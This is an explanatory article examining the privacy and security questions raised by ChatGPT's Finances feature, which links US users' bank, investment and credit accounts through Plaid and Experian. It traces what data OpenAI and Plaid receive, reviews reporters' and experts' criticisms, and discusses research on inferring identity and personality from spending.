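# Privacy and security concerns over ChatGPT's access to users' bank accounts

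## What the feature does and how it was received

The US company OpenAI added a personal finance section called Finances to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2026. Users in the United States can link bank, card, loan and investment accounts, view a dashboard of balances and spending, and ask questions that ChatGPT answers from the account records. On 15 May, the day OpenAI announced the feature, people on social media asked who would agree to link their accounts. Technology reporters and a banking columnist soon raised the question more carefully. Anyone deciding whether to link an account has to weigh the feature's benefits against what may happen to the records once they leave the bank.

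### How Finances works

OpenAI connects to banks through Plaid, a data aggregator that fetches a customer's records from banks and passes them to an app with the customer's consent. The payment app Venmo and the brokerage Robinhood also use Plaid, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* points out, so many people have already used it. To link an account, a user opens Finances, selects Plaid, signs in, chooses which institutions and accounts to connect, and returns to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page that set out the current terms in November 2026, copying and sorting the records usually takes a few minutes and in rare cases several hours. After that, the data syncs automatically. Plaid reaches more than 12,000 financial institutions, but some share balances without a full transaction history, which leaves gaps in the dashboard.

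ChatGPT has read-only access, which lets it view account data but not move money or change the account. It cannot pay a bill, make a trade, open or close an account, or file a tax return. OpenAI told users at launch, in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), that ChatGPT also cannot see full account numbers. Read-only access removes the risk that a badly worded request or a software error could empty an account, but it does not address concerns about what someone could learn from the records.

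ChatGPT also saves facts about a user's money and goals from conversations, called financial memories, and uses them to answer later financial questions. OpenAI's examples include a loan from the user's parents and rent split with a partner, details that bank records might omit or leave unexplained. Users can view and delete these memories on the Finances page.

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) reproduced several questions that OpenAI suggests, including "What did my recent vacation actually cost me?" and one about whether a parent can afford to take a lower-paying job to spend more time with the children. OpenAI's launch announcement best shows what linking adds, because it includes two answers to the same request for help saving a little more over the next few months.

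Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave generic advice, such as picking a target, eating out less, cancelling duplicate subscriptions and automating a transfer on payday. With linked accounts, it based its advice on one user's spending between 1 February and 9 May: about $2,150 on groceries and household goods, $1,620 on dining and drinks, $1,450 on transport, $1,250 on shopping and $420 on subscriptions and bills. It proposed monthly caps of $450 for dining, $300 for shopping and $400 for transport, plus a grocery budget of $125 to $150 a week, and estimated the total saving at about $705 a month.

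The second answer is far more specific, but its savings estimate is wrong by its own figures. The spending covers 98 days, just over three months, so this user was spending about $500 a month on dining. A cap of $450 would save about $50, not the plan's $150 to $250. The same calculation gives savings of roughly $90 on shopping (the plan had $150 to $250) and $50 on transport (the plan had $100 to $200). With groceries and a small subscription clean-up added, the caps would save between $240 and $345 a month, at best half the advertised total. Even if none of the spending fell in May, the saving would reach only about $510. OpenAI chose this exchange to show off the feature, and a user who followed its advice to move $500 into savings automatically each month could easily come up short.

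OpenAI has a broader measure of quality, an internal test of difficult personal finance tasks that it worked on with more than 50 finance professionals. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and the costlier GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. Those scores date from May, and OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to its newer GPT-6 models in October. Any model can also give misleading answers because of the underlying data. OpenAI warns on its help page that a spending breakdown may count transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending transactions as spending. Users can ask which transactions went into an answer and correct the categories, which is worth doing before they act on a number.

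### The rollout, and what it cost to get in

Finances began as a preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, on the web and on iPhones. Access cost at least $100 a month at launch. Quartz (2026) gave the price of Pro as $100 and The Next Web gave it as $200. OpenAI offered Pro at both prices, having introduced a $100 plan on 9 April and kept the $200 one, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

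OpenAI extended the feature to the $20 Plus plan and to Android phones on 25 June (the release notes list it under 26 June). On 21 September it added credit reports and scores from Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, at first for Plus and Pro users. The Experian and Plaid connections are separate, so a user can have just one. On 2 October OpenAI opened Finances to people on the Free and Go plans, a date also listed in *Julkaisutiedot* (2026), the Finnish edition of its product updates. In less than five months, the feature had gone from requiring a subscription of at least $100 a month to being free to US users. Nearly all the criticism dates from the period when it required that subscription and few people could try it.

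In April, OpenAI took over the team of Hiro Finance, a start-up with an AI tool for personal finance. The Next Web reports that Hiro shut down on 20 April and deleted its users' data by 13 May. The AI search company Perplexity added its own Plaid connection for bank, card and brokerage accounts on 14 May, a day before OpenAI's announcement. Critics could have asked Perplexity many of the same questions they asked OpenAI.

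OpenAI has said it wants the feature to do more than answer questions. In its launch announcement, it described a user getting a credit card recommendation and then applying inside ChatGPT, with help from the tax and accounting software company Intuit. Plaid's chief executive, Zach Perret, told Bloomberg, as quoted by Quartz, that "what we launch with is not what we'll end with". Access was still read-only in November 2026, but that could change, so anyone who links an account because of this limit has reason to check from time to time that it still applies.

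### Reporters' questions and experts' warnings

The first news reports were sceptical but made few specific allegations. In *OpenAI now wants ChatGPT to access your bank accounts*, published by The Verge, Weatherbed (2026) told readers that their trust in AI was about to be tested, under the line "After your health records, anything goes." In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Bank Account*, Ece Yildirim imagined a wary reader wondering why anyone would want to do this, and mentioned an earlier ChatGPT data leak. Yildirim attributed the safety assurances to OpenAI without endorsing them. Neither reporter identified a fault in Finances itself. Both questioned whether OpenAI had earned this much trust, a reasonable question that is hard to answer from a launch announcement.

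Scott Younker raised more concrete concerns in Tom's Guide's *What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI* (2026). Younker wrote that OpenAI had not explained whether it would train its models on users' financial data or sell the data to third parties, or what protection users would have after a breach. OpenAI had already answered the first question in its announcement, which tied financial conversations to the training setting each user chooses for all of ChatGPT, as Quartz reported in its launch coverage. The announcement does not address data sales or protection after a breach, and Younker was right to press OpenAI on both.

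The Next Web's analysis argued that a human financial adviser has a legal duty to act in the client's best interest, while ChatGPT has no such duty even though using it feels like getting professional advice. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that ChatGPT is "not a fiduciary", the term for someone who owes that duty. The article also objected to combining advertising and bank data in one product. That objection has carried more weight since October, when Finances became available on the plans where OpenAI shows ads.

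*OpenAI wants your bank-account data; can you trust them with it?*, a column in American Banker, compared OpenAI with the Medici bank of Renaissance Florence, whose clients trusted its secrecy. The bank kept a second, secret set of books, hidden so well that nobody found them until 1950. The columnist doubted that OpenAI or any other AI company had shown itself that trustworthy, or that sharing bank data with anyone except a banker was wise, given the skill of today's hackers. The columnist also disclosed an expected payment from the AI company Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors, and admitted that this might breed extra distrust.

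The column's argument about OpenAI is weak because it examines none of the safeguards. Its closing question also applies to budgeting apps, since anyone who has connected a bank account to one already shares bank data with someone other than a banker. The column doesn't compare OpenAI with the budgeting app, which would be the useful comparison for these users.

Experts gave fewer but more specific warnings. The clearest came from Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University. According to NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, she warned that linked accounts let ChatGPT build revealing profiles, and that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. The risk with joint accounts remains even if OpenAI keeps every promise it has made, because one holder can link the account for both.

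The industry analysts in the coverage commented on demand and strategy, and their remarks are not evidence that the feature is safe or unsafe. Dylan Lerner of Javelin Research described OpenAI's purchases of finance start-ups as a bid for "share of mind" among consumers. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, the PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang called personal finance one of the most discussed uses of generative AI.

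The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents (events that caused harm) and AI hazards (events that plausibly could). Its entry on Finances, *ChatGPT Launches Financial Management Feature, Raising Privacy Concerns*, is labelled a "hazard". An AI system wrote both the summary and the reasoning behind the label, and the OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, so citing the entry as an OECD finding against ChatGPT would be a serious overstatement. According to the reasoning, no direct harm had been reported, but it is based on coverage of the launch and cannot show whether anything has gone wrong in the months since.

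### Social media, and better measures of opinion

The harshest language came from social media. Younker's article takes its title from a reply on X by Andrew Zehnder. Another reply mentioned a new class action lawsuit alleging that OpenAI shared ChatGPT data with Google and Meta. On Reddit's technology forum, one user wrote that the feature "sounds like malware", and another would not have trusted even a parent with a bank account. Some users praised the feature. In one reply, Shaunak Diwan called the move from answering questions to understanding a person's finances "a real shift".

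These comments are close to worthless as evidence of public opinion, as Younker partly concedes. Younker warns that X is full of bots, and the one thread Younker found on the main ChatGPT forum had four comments. People who post about a product launch are also self-selected, and angry posts spread easily. Younker noticed, with some surprise, that the forums for ChatGPT users and for Pro subscribers were barely discussing the news, though only Pro subscribers could use the feature. The comments are more useful as a list of concerns to check. The lawsuit, for example, is a matter of record regardless of who mentions it.

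Surveys give firmer evidence of public opinion, but they cover AI in general or its use by financial companies, not linking a bank account to ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that more Americans were using chatbots while views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults. Of the 5,119 US adults surveyed, 49% used chatbots and 59% did not trust companies to manage the technology responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a February Economist poll by YouGov (2026), 58% trusted AI little or not at all.

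For its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), Consumer Reports asked Americans about the biggest risks of financial companies using AI. Errors were picked by 45%, job losses by 41% and weaker data security by 36%, although 49% had named data security as a top priority for their financial services. More people were worried about errors than about weaker data security, which is almost the reverse of the emphasis in coverage of Finances. The consultancy Deloitte found that 83% of the bank customers it surveyed would feel anxious about an AI agent acting on their finances without approval, which Finances can't do for now because its access is read-only.

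Distrust has not stopped people from asking chatbots for financial advice. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that 55% of the 2,500 consumers in a TD Bank survey had sought such advice from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, up from 10% a year earlier. An increase is believable, but its reported size is less so, because 55% is more than the 49% of adults who use chatbots at all, according to Pew. Either TD's sample overrepresented keen AI users or its question covered more than Pew's did.

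### The case for linking

OpenAI's main argument is that people already do a clumsier version of this. It says more than 200 million people come to ChatGPT every month with questions about budgets, investments and financial plans. Younker found the number "preposterous". It is OpenAI's own count, it covers a loose range of topics, and the announcement does not limit it to the United States, the only country where the feature works. It also counts everyone who asks about money, and doesn't measure how many would hand over their records. Still, the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Someone who types balances and debts into ChatGPT from memory is already giving OpenAI financial information and getting answers based on guesswork. Linking accounts improves that person's answers but gives OpenAI a much fuller and constantly updated record.

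Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), makes a related case in *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*. Robinson says a useful answer requires nearly all of a person's accounts in one place and software that can decipher the cryptic descriptions banks attach to transactions. Among consumers who have used AI for money matters, Robinson adds, 64% feel better able to judge financial products because of it, and 53% credit it with helping them control everyday spending.

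Both percentages come from a report that Plaid published a month earlier, which Dammeir (2026) summarised in *How AI is shifting customer expectations for fintech products* for the companies that buy Plaid's services. Plaid sponsored the research and makes money from connections like this one. Neither Robinson nor Dammeir gives a sample size. Plaid put these questions only to people already using AI for their finances, and those who were disappointed have presumably stopped using it. The answers are also impressions, and were not checked against whether anyone's spending or choices improved. They show that many people who use AI for their finances are content with it, but not that linking accounts helps. The same research found that 74% of consumers want the option to review important financial decisions made by AI, a figure Robinson left out.

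Independent writers have found merit in the feature too. ConsumerAffairs said the connection could help its readers get ahead financially, but advised caution. A columnist for the Standard-Examiner, a Utah newspaper, thought ChatGPT was helpful for routine budgeting and paying off debt, but recommended that people with complicated finances see a qualified expert. The columnist considered exposure of the data a bigger risk than bad advice.

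Three days after the launch, PCWorld published *ChatGPT can access your bank accounts now. Here’s why I’m not ready* (2026). The writer approved of nearly all the safeguards, including read-only access, the option to disconnect, and financial memories gathered in one place where a user can delete them. The exception was the training setting, which the writer advised every user to turn off. Plaid seemed no more or less secure to the writer than Intuit, which already had access to the writer's bank and investment accounts for use in the budgeting program Quicken. The writer still declined to connect any accounts to ChatGPT.

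The reason was that transactions reveal intimate details about a person, the writer argued, and a single card statement can hold many that its owner would rather keep private. A user can limit the exposure by linking only some accounts, but the answers get worse with fewer accounts. The writer suggested keeping financial discussions to temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history, as a possible workaround. Under the terms OpenAI published at launch, temporary chats cannot access linked accounts, so this would not have worked.

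## Tracing what data reaches OpenAI

The PCWorld writer worried about how much a single card statement reveals. The electronic records behind Finances can hold more than a printed statement, such as the coordinates of the shop where someone paid. Following the data from one checking account, from the bank's login page to an answer in ChatGPT, helps show which of these details reach OpenAI and who else keeps a copy.

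### Signing in and choosing accounts

Plaid runs its own sign-in window, called Link, which opens when a user chooses to connect an account. The user picks a bank there, and the next step depends on the bank.

For accounts at many of the largest US banks, Link sends the user to the bank's own website or app to sign in and approve the sharing, then returns them to ChatGPT. This method uses an industry standard called OAuth. According to Plaid's *OAuth guide*, a Chase customer with the bank's app installed may be able to sign in with a fingerprint or face scan. The bank then gives Plaid a token, a string of characters that gives access to the approved data. Plaid tells consumers that it does not access or store their password in these cases, and that it uses the token to reconnect at regular intervals.

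At other institutions, the user types their bank username and password into Plaid's window, and Plaid signs in for them. According to Plaid's *End User Privacy Policy* (2025), Plaid may also collect the answers to security questions and any one-time passcode needed to sign in. Some ChatGPT users evidently connect this way, because OpenAI advises people whose login fails to retype their username and password without autofill and check capitalization.

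The token is much safer than the password because it gives access only to the data the customer approved. Someone with the password could do most of what the customer can do online, including paying people. Read-only access limits ChatGPT, but it would not limit a thief who stole a password from Plaid. Users can tell which method applies by where the password box appears. If it is in Plaid's window instead of on the bank's own site or app, Plaid would receive the password, and users who don't want that can stop before typing it.

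OpenAI does not need the password in either case. Plaid's *Introduction to Transactions* describes the exchange. When the user finishes signing in, the app receives a first token, swaps it for an access token and uses that to request records. Plaid's *Transactions*, a more detailed reference page, specifies that every request must also include the app's own Plaid credentials, so a stolen access token would not work by itself. Plaid wrote these pages for all its business customers, but they are a fair guide to what happens in ChatGPT because a Plaid representative told American Banker that OpenAI's connection works the same way as everyone else's.

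Users also choose which accounts to connect, and Plaid's *How we handle your financial data* says the company will tell them clearly up front which ones it will share. That choice limits what OpenAI receives, but it may not limit what Plaid collects. Plaid warns that it may collect data from every account a customer can reach with the same login, and its privacy policy says this includes joint accounts. If someone links a checking account but leaves out savings held with a spouse, Plaid may still collect the savings data even if ChatGPT doesn't receive it.

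### How far back the history goes

Once it has access, OpenAI asks Plaid for past transactions. An app can request between 30 and 730 days of history, and gets 90 if it doesn't specify. Plaid then keeps every new transaction it receives while the account stays linked. An account that started with the two-year maximum and stayed linked for two more years could supply about four years of spending.

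OpenAI has not published how many days of transaction history it requests. Its launch example covered spending from 1 February to 9 May, while a 90-day history ending on 9 May would have begun on 9 February. This is only weak evidence of a longer request, because the tester may have linked the account earlier or OpenAI may have invented the figures. Finances also has to find subscriptions and upcoming bills, and Plaid recommends at least 180 days of history for its tool that detects recurring payments, which is a better reason to expect a long request. A cautious user would assume that OpenAI gets the full two years.

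The most recent 30 days of transactions usually arrive first and the rest follow, which may explain some of the wait after linking. Plaid then typically checks the bank for new transactions one to four times a day and notifies the app when it finds any. It updates most debts about once a day and investments at least once each trading day.

### What each record can contain

OpenAI says ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and liabilities (money the user owes). These categories cover a lot of detail, and the second column of the table lists the main fields in the transaction reference page, Plaid's *Liabilities* and Plaid's *Introduction to Investments*. The third column lists what OpenAI has confirmed, either directly or by describing a dashboard or answer that requires it.

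| Record | What Plaid can supply | What OpenAI has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | Current and available balance, credit or overdraft limit, currency, account name and type, last two to four characters of the account number | Balances |
| Transactions | Amount, dates, merchant, spending category, street address and coordinates, store number, whether the purchase was online or in a shop, cheque number; for transfers, the payer, the payee and the payer's note | Amounts, dates, categories and merchants |
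| Investments | Name and price of each security, quantity held, value, original cost, date and price of each purchase; trades, dividends and fees for up to 24 months | Holdings, position size, current value and daily change |
| Liabilities | Interest rates, minimum payments, due dates, last payment, overdue status; for some loans, the original amount, guarantor, property address and loan account number | Loan details, interest rates and due dates, where the lender supplies them |

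OpenAI has not confirmed that it receives some of the most personal fields, or said that it discards them. These include the payer's note on a transfer, which can contain whatever the payer typed, and the mortgage record's address field, which can include the home's full street address. Plaid automatically includes a shop's address in the same record as the amount and date, so OpenAI probably receives the address whenever Plaid has it, even if ChatGPT never uses it. But Plaid sends the bank's original, uncleaned description of a purchase only to apps that request it.

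An account's type can reveal personal information even without transaction data. Plaid's list of account types includes health savings accounts, accounts for food and cash benefits, crypto exchanges and custodial accounts held for children, although Finances may not support all of them.

Some transaction records are incomplete. Plaid reports that amounts, dates and descriptions are always present, that it typically identifies the merchant in 97% of transactions that have one, and that it assigns a category to 95%. Location data is less complete because it exists only for in-person purchases, and large chains are much more likely to supply it than small local shops.

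The example record below is for an invented purchase, but it follows Plaid's format for a card payment at a pharmacy.

| Field | Invented value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Account ID | A long random code | Identifies which linked account paid |
| Transaction ID | Another random code | Identifies this purchase |
| Amount | 38.60 | Positive because money left the account |
| Currency | USD | US dollars |
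| Authorised date | 13 November 2026 | When the bank approved the payment |
| Posted date | 16 November 2026 | When the payment settled |
| Merchant | Lakeview Pharmacy | Plaid's tidied version of the bank's description |
| Address | 410 Example Street, Madison, WI 53703 | Where the purchase took place |
| Coordinates | 43.07, −89.38 | The same place on a map |
| Store number | 0412 | The chain's own number for the branch |
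| Payment channel | In store | The customer paid in person |
| Category | Medical, pharmacy | Plaid's guess at the purpose |
| Category confidence | Very high | Plaid is more than 98% sure of the category |
| Pending | No | The payment has already settled |
| Payer, payee, note | Empty | Plaid fills these in only for transfers between banks |

The record shows that the customer was at a particular pharmacy on a particular day, but not whether the $38.60 went on a prescription or shampoo, because it has no field for the items bought. Hundreds of such records can support much more detailed inferences about someone's life.

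US users can check OpenAI's description of the data it receives by using Plaid Portal, a separate dashboard run by Plaid. It shows which accounts they have connected to which apps and what types of data each app has received. It may not show whether OpenAI receives a particular field, such as a shop's address, but it should show whether OpenAI receives any type of data it has not mentioned.

### Account numbers and payments

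OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers. This is credible for checking and savings accounts because Plaid's standard record for them contains only the last few characters of the account number. Apps that need full account and routing numbers get them through a separate Plaid product called Auth, which OpenAI has no obvious need for in a feature that cannot make payments.

The promise is harder to reconcile with loan data. The sample records in Plaid's *Introduction to Liabilities* include what look like complete account numbers for a student loan, a mortgage and another loan. Some lenders mask the number before it reaches Plaid, but others apparently do not. OpenAI could make its statement true by removing or shortening these numbers before ChatGPT reads the record. But the statement covers only what ChatGPT can see, and OpenAI has not said whether the full numbers reach its servers.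 The gap is small, since a loan number is less useful to a thief than a checking account number, but OpenAI could close it with a brief clarification.

OpenAI rules out changes to account settings and retirement contributions, as well as payments, trades and the other actions that read-only access excludes. These limits come from how OpenAI set up Finances, not from Plaid's technology. Plaid sells other products that let an app collect payments from a bank account or automate transfers between brokerages. OpenAI could therefore add payments without changing supplier, which is a reason for users to read any new consent screen carefully.

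### What Experian adds

The credit connection does not go through Plaid. A user fills in a form run by Experian, which checks the user's identity and asks for permission to share the credit file. Experian collects the identity details, and OpenAI receives the connection status and the credit data the user has authorised. OpenAI tells users to put personal details and verification codes in Experian's form and never in the chat, where they would become part of the conversation.

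Experian supplies a credit report, a score and alerts about important changes, such as a new account, a new address or a lender's check on the file. The report lists the user's credit accounts, with balances, limits and payment history, and the lenders that have checked the file. The score is a VantageScore 3.0, which runs from 300 to 850 and which only some lenders use. Connecting does not lower the score. The report and score update monthly, so a recent card payment may appear in the Plaid data weeks before the Experian data.

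A user who wants to keep a debt private can leave that credit card or loan unlinked in Plaid, but connecting Experian could still reveal it to ChatGPT, because a credit report lists whatever accounts lenders have reported to Experian. Turning off credit alerts does not prevent this, since the monthly updates continue until the user disconnects Experian.

### Where the data goes inside ChatGPT

At launch, Javelin analyst Dylan Lerner asked American Banker, "What data will the AI model see, retain and consume?" The answer differs for the stored records, the part the model reads, and the text it writes.

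The synced account data is the full copy on OpenAI's systems. It feeds the dashboard and remains stored whether or not the user asks a question. OpenAI says Finances may still show data from the last successful sync when a bank is unavailable, which it could not do if it fetched everything from the bank each time. This copy matters most in a breach because it can include years of transactions the user has never discussed with ChatGPT.

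The model reads from that copy when a question relates to the user's finances. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT selects the records or how many it reads at once. A question about last month's restaurant bills might need only a few dozen transactions, while a plan to buy a house could draw on every linked account. ChatGPT can also use the linked data in ordinary conversations outside the Finances page. It may cite the records behind an answer, which shows the user part of what it read.

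The answer then stays in the conversation. It usually contains much less than the bank records, but it can reveal more at a glance because ChatGPT has already done the analysis. In the savings plan that OpenAI published at launch, the answer included the user's salary of $110,000, spending totals for five categories and the names of two shops. Disconnecting the bank accounts doesn't delete the conversation, so anyone who opened it, including an intruder who took over the ChatGPT account, could still read these details without access to the bank records. Financial memories hold a separate copy of selected facts, including any corrections that the user has asked ChatGPT to remember.

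### What OpenAI has disclosed about storage

OpenAI has published very little about how it protects the synced account data. Neither the launch announcement nor the help page, as it stood six months after launch, explains how the company stores and secures users' financial data. American Banker asked about this at launch and received no reply before publication, though companies often miss reporters' deadlines.

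Plaid's representative told the newspaper that the company uses encrypted connections to link accounts to ChatGPT, which protects the data on its way to OpenAI. In its two main documents on Finances, OpenAI does not say whether it also encrypts the stored copy, or who holds the keys. It also does not say which country it keeps the records in, which employees or contractors can open them, or whether it logs each time someone does.

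Slightly more is known about how financial data is separated from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI calls financial memories "a dedicated type of memory". It can also delete synced account data without deleting conversations, so the two must be at least partly separate. But neither fact amounts to a commitment to keep bank records in a different database with tighter access. Financial conversations appear in the same history as other chats and are subject to the same data controls.

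OpenAI's help page lists Plaid's certifications under two international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 27701 for privacy. It also notes that Plaid complies with SOC 2, a framework for auditing how companies protect customer data. These assurances are worthwhile, but they don't cover the copy of users' data that OpenAI holds, and the page offers no equivalent for it.

None of this shows that OpenAI's security is poor. Encryption and restricted staff access are standard at large technology companies, and OpenAI may well apply both to Finances. But users deciding whether to link an account have to take these protections on trust, even though OpenAI could describe them in a few paragraphs without helping an attacker.

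### What Plaid keeps and shares

Linking an account to ChatGPT also gives data to Plaid, under Plaid's own terms. Depending on the service, Plaid may collect a user's name, date of birth, Social Security number, contact details, account records, and device information, including location. It can also infer facts such as annual income. Plaid stores data in Amazon data centres in the United States and has controls meant to limit access to staff with a business reason. This is more than OpenAI has disclosed about Finances, though still fairly general.

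Plaid delivers records to apps, but its policy also allows it to use the data to improve its services, develop new products, detect fraud and draw insights from transactions. Its Bank Intelligence product gives banks insights based on the connections their customers make through Plaid, partly so that the banks can personalise what they offer. Someone who links an account only to get a budget from ChatGPT may therefore also contribute data to products sold to banks.

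The Plaid spokesperson told American Banker that the company shares financial data "only ever with consumers' consent". That overstates the protection, because Plaid's written policy permits sharing without fresh consent to comply with a court order or subpoena, to prevent fraud, or as part of a merger or sale of the business. Most financial companies reserve similar rights, and Plaid states that it does not share data with outside companies for their marketing. The policy does not govern what an app does with the records, so once OpenAI has its copy, users have to rely on OpenAI's promises.

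Plaid's past gives people some reason to read the terms closely. In 2021 it agreed to settle class actions in which consumers accused it of using their bank logins to collect and sell detailed financial data without permission. Judge Donna Ryu of the federal court in Northern California gave the $58 million settlement final approval on 20 July 2022, according to *Final Approval Granted to $58 Million Settlement in Plaid Consumer Privacy Lawsuit* (2022), published by Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represented the consumers. Vixio's *US Judge Approves Plaid Privacy Suit Settlement* (2022) reported that the case covered about 98 million Plaid users. If all of them had claimed, each would have received about 59 cents before legal fees. The judge awarded the lawyers $11 million from the fund, according to Daily Journal's *$58M deal settles class privacy claims against fintech firm Plaid* (2022).

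The settlement ended the case without a trial, so no court ruled on whether Plaid had sold anyone's data. Vixio presented the accusation as fact when it described the money as going to people "whose data was sold without consent". Lieff Cabraser emphasised that the judge had recognised the strength of the consumers' claims. But National Law Review's *Financial Technology Provider Data Privacy Settlement Granted Preliminary Court Approval* noted that the court had earlier dismissed part of the case, and Orrick's *Court grants final approval of privacy class action settlement* (2022) added that the judge called the claim under California's anti-phishing law "relatively untested".

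The changes Plaid had to make matter more to today's users than the settlement money. According to JURIST's *Plaid agrees to pay $58M in data privacy class action lawsuit* (2021), the main terms required Plaid to store only information "necessary for Plaid to offer its services" unless a user expressly agreed to more, and to delete transaction data from people who had never connected an account to an app. Plaid also agreed to explain more clearly what it collects and to tell the people covered by the settlement how to manage their connections, according to Privacy World's *Financial Technology Company Reaches $58 Million Settlement to Resolve Data Privacy Litigations* (2021).

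Where a bank now handles the sign-in itself, Plaid never receives the login details at the centre of the lawsuit. Customers of other banks still give Plaid their passwords when they link an account to ChatGPT, so the lawsuit is a good reason for them to check what Plaid Portal shows.

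## Judging what the records and chats reveal together

The invented pharmacy record does not show what the customer bought, but the customer might mention it to ChatGPT when asking how to budget for a new prescription. Once someone links an account, OpenAI holds both their bank records and their conversations, which often reveal the reasons for their spending. This is a stronger objection to Finances than the general complaint that bank data is private, because it identifies what changes when a chatbot receives the data.

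### The argument about pooling

Ridhi Shetty, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, argued in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that financial data could expose "deeply personal details" even with the limits on what ChatGPT can see and do. These details range from someone's habits and weak points to their relationships. Rosanna Bellini made much the same point in her warning about revealing profiles, which NYU summarised. Both are concerned with inference, because a profile can include conclusions that no bank recorded, such as that a customer is ill or about to move house.

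Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of Tom's Guide, thinks the chats are the more intimate record. In *Forget bank accounts*, she describes using ChatGPT to journal almost every night, to talk when she is anxious, and to learn what to expect before medical appointments. She could cancel a stolen debit card, and she coped with identity theft, but she thought the exposure of years of these conversations would be harder to recover from. She had not linked her bank account, but that same morning she had talked to ChatGPT about something she was struggling with.

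Caswell's ranking is probably right for someone who uses ChatGPT as a diary, but not for someone who uses it for recipes. It also doesn't account for how the two records are created. Users choose what to type, and they can exaggerate, explore a hypothetical or ask on a friend's behalf. A bank account records purchases that its owner would never mention to anyone, with exact dates and amounts. Bank records can therefore confirm which parts of the chats are true, and the chats can explain ambiguous payments. Someone who asks ChatGPT about gambling addiction may be writing an essay, but that is less likely if they also send $300 to a betting site every Friday.

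OpenAI presents this combination as the main benefit of the feature, writing in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could "connect the dots across your accounts, your goals, and what you've already shared". OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that ChatGPT can learn more from the two records together than from either one, but they disagree about whether the user gains enough to justify combining them.

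TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature* gives a real example of the exchange. ChatGPT flagged a few large purchases at unfamiliar places and offered more information about them. The reviewer volunteered that they were gifts, and ChatGPT concluded that everyday spending had stayed fairly steady even though the month's total had risen. The explanation improved the answer, but it also gave OpenAI a fact that the bank did not have.

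A detailed profile harms the person it describes only if someone uses it against them, whether through targeted advertising, theft or pressure from someone at home. Any of these could do more damage when the profile contains more, so it matters how much the data reveals.

### How much researchers have inferred from spending

Researchers have tested whether card records can single out a person and whether spending reveals personality. The results for the first are much stronger.

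In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The purchases came from 10,000 shops, according to the MIT Media Lab's summary of its study. The data contained no names or account numbers, but a random number linked all purchases made with the same card. The researchers wanted to find out how much an outsider would need to know about someone to pick out that person's card.

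An outsider who knew where and when four of a person's purchases took place could pick out 90% of people in the data. Suppose a colleague remembers where you bought lunch on Monday, coffee on Tuesday, shoes on Thursday and petrol on Friday. If only one card in the data was used in all four places on those days, it is yours, and the colleague can see everything else you bought with it in those three months. Making the details coarser gave little protection, and women were easier to pick out than men. The three pieces of data mentioned in the Media Lab's summary (date, location and price) describe each purchase, so the 90% figure still depends on knowing about four purchases.

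OpenAI does not need this technique because it already stores the records under the user's account. The study is more relevant to any copy that a company keeps, shares or sells after removing the names. A promise to "anonymise" transactions offers little reassurance if the shops and dates remain. Chats could make matching easier, since people often mention where they went and when. But de Montjoye and colleagues measured how distinctive people's records were. To identify someone, an outsider would still have to obtain the data and learn about the four purchases from somewhere else.

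The evidence on personality is weaker. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) combined two million spending records from 2,193 people with their survey answers. The participants used a British money-management app and had consented to the research, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Your Spending Data May Reveal Aspects of Your Personality*. The survey measured materialism, self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then estimated each person's scores from their spending using a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

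The estimates of the Big Five personality traits had a correlation of 0.15 with the survey scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Correcting for measurement error raised this to 0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 would place someone on the correct side of average about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The estimates were more accurate for some narrower traits, such as materialism.

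Gladstone and Matz later tried again with Tovanich, Centellegher and other colleagues, using more detailed measures of spending. *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns* used the transactions of 1,306 bank customers to measure what they bought and how varied, regular and bunched together their spending was. Inferring one person's traits was still difficult.

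These results are mildly reassuring about whether ChatGPT could read a stranger's character from a list of purchases, since personality showed up only faintly across thousands of them. They are less reassuring about specific secrets, because a single payment to a fertility clinic or a bail bond company can reveal a great deal. The programs in these studies also had no conversations to work with, whereas ChatGPT can recognise what a business does from its name and combine that with what the user has typed. It might therefore infer more than these programs did, but neither team tested it.

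### Nine transactions and two remarks

The table below shows nine entries from an invented user's checking account in October 2026, with the groceries and other routine spending left out.

| Date | Entry | Amount | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Salary from a dental practice | +$2,140 | The user works there |
| 5 October | Cash withdrawal | −$200 | Very little |
| 9 October | Family law firm | −$150 | A consultation, perhaps about divorce or custody |
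| 12 October | Cash withdrawal | −$200 | Possibly a weekly habit |
| 14 October | Self-storage company | −$89 | Someone needs space for belongings |
| 19 October | Cash withdrawal | −$200 | A third Monday in a row |
| 20 October | Counselling practice | −$40 | Possibly the patient's share of a therapy bill |
| 23 October | Apartment application fee | −$55 | Someone hopes to rent a new home |
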